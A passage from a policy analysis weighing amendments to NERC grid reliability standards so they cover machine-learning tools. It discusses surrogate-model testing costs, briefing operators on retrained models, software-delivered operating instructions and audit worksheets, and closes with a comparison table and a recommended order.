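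The testing could take a lot of computing. To show with 95% confidence that a surrogate misses no more than 1% of overloads, engineers would need about 300 test overloads with no misses. Doing this for each of 20 significant outages would take 6,000 overloads. If one contingency in 200 causes an overload, engineers would have to solve about 1.2 million cases to find them. At 0.9 seconds each, this would take 300 hours on one processor, and the company would have to repeat it for every new version of the surrogate. Engineers could reduce the work by simulating heavily loaded networks, and a small utility could ask its Reliability Coordinator or supplier to do the testing.

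**Amend PER-005 to cover model changes.**

> When a software update changes the advice that System Operators receive for a listed task, the entity shall brief them before they use the update. The entity shall treat the task as modified if the share of test cases in which the advice differs exceeds the limit stated in its methodology.

Operators would then learn about each monthly retraining before working with the new version. Briefing 40 operators for two hours on each of 12 versions a year would take 960 operator-hours, compared with 160 for two versions. Many companies would choose the slower schedule and accept a somewhat older model. A change that makes the advice dangerous in only a few cases could also fall below the threshold, so the briefing should describe the worst new errors as well as the average change.

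**Amend the definition of an Operating Instruction.**

> A command that software delivers to a person by voice or in writing is an Operating Instruction only if a System Operator approved its content before delivery.

The plant would then have to obey an order read out by a synthetic voice only if an operator had approved it. The words "to a person" exclude automatic dispatch signals. COM-002 would need a matching change so that the operator who approved the order also confirms the plant's reply. The plant would still need some way to check whether anyone had approved the call. NERC might find this amendment hard to adopt, because COM-002-4 took eight rounds of comment and ballot, and changing the definition could reopen those arguments.

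**Rely on guidance and audit worksheets.**

> List each tool that informed a Real-time Assessment on the sampled days, the version in use, and the evidence that this version met the entity's criteria.

NERC could add this request to its TOP-010 worksheet without a ballot. It already publishes worksheets and practice guides for its auditors, and Texas RE (2026) listed several new ones in August. The request would give auditors in different regions the same starting point, but it could not create a new duty, so a company with weak criteria could answer every question and still pass.

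NERC could pair the worksheet with a request for data, which is the method FERC chose for the virtualization exceptions. Companies would report which machine-learning tools they use, what they use them for, and how often they have had to switch one off.

| Option | Gap it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary definition | The lack of a shared term | Everything else, until a requirement uses the term | Disputes over older forecasting software |
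| TOP-010 terms | Tools that pass because they always return an answer | Alarm rankers and generation tools | Testing every version |
| PER-005 terms | Retraining that operators do not hear about | Rare but serious changes below the threshold | Operators' time, and less frequent updates |
| Operating Instruction | Doubt about orders that software delivers | Whether a particular call is genuine | Reopening a definition that three standards use |
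| Guidance and worksheets | Auditors asking different questions | Weak criteria | Small, mainly paperwork |

The worksheet and the data request should come first, because they are quick and would supply the evidence that an authorization request needs. The TOP-010 terms should come next, since a surrogate can hide an overload without anyone breaching the present text. PER-005 will matter more as companies begin to retrain tools often, and until then a company can put the same rule in its own methodology. The Operating Instruction amendment can wait until a company plans to let software call a power plant.
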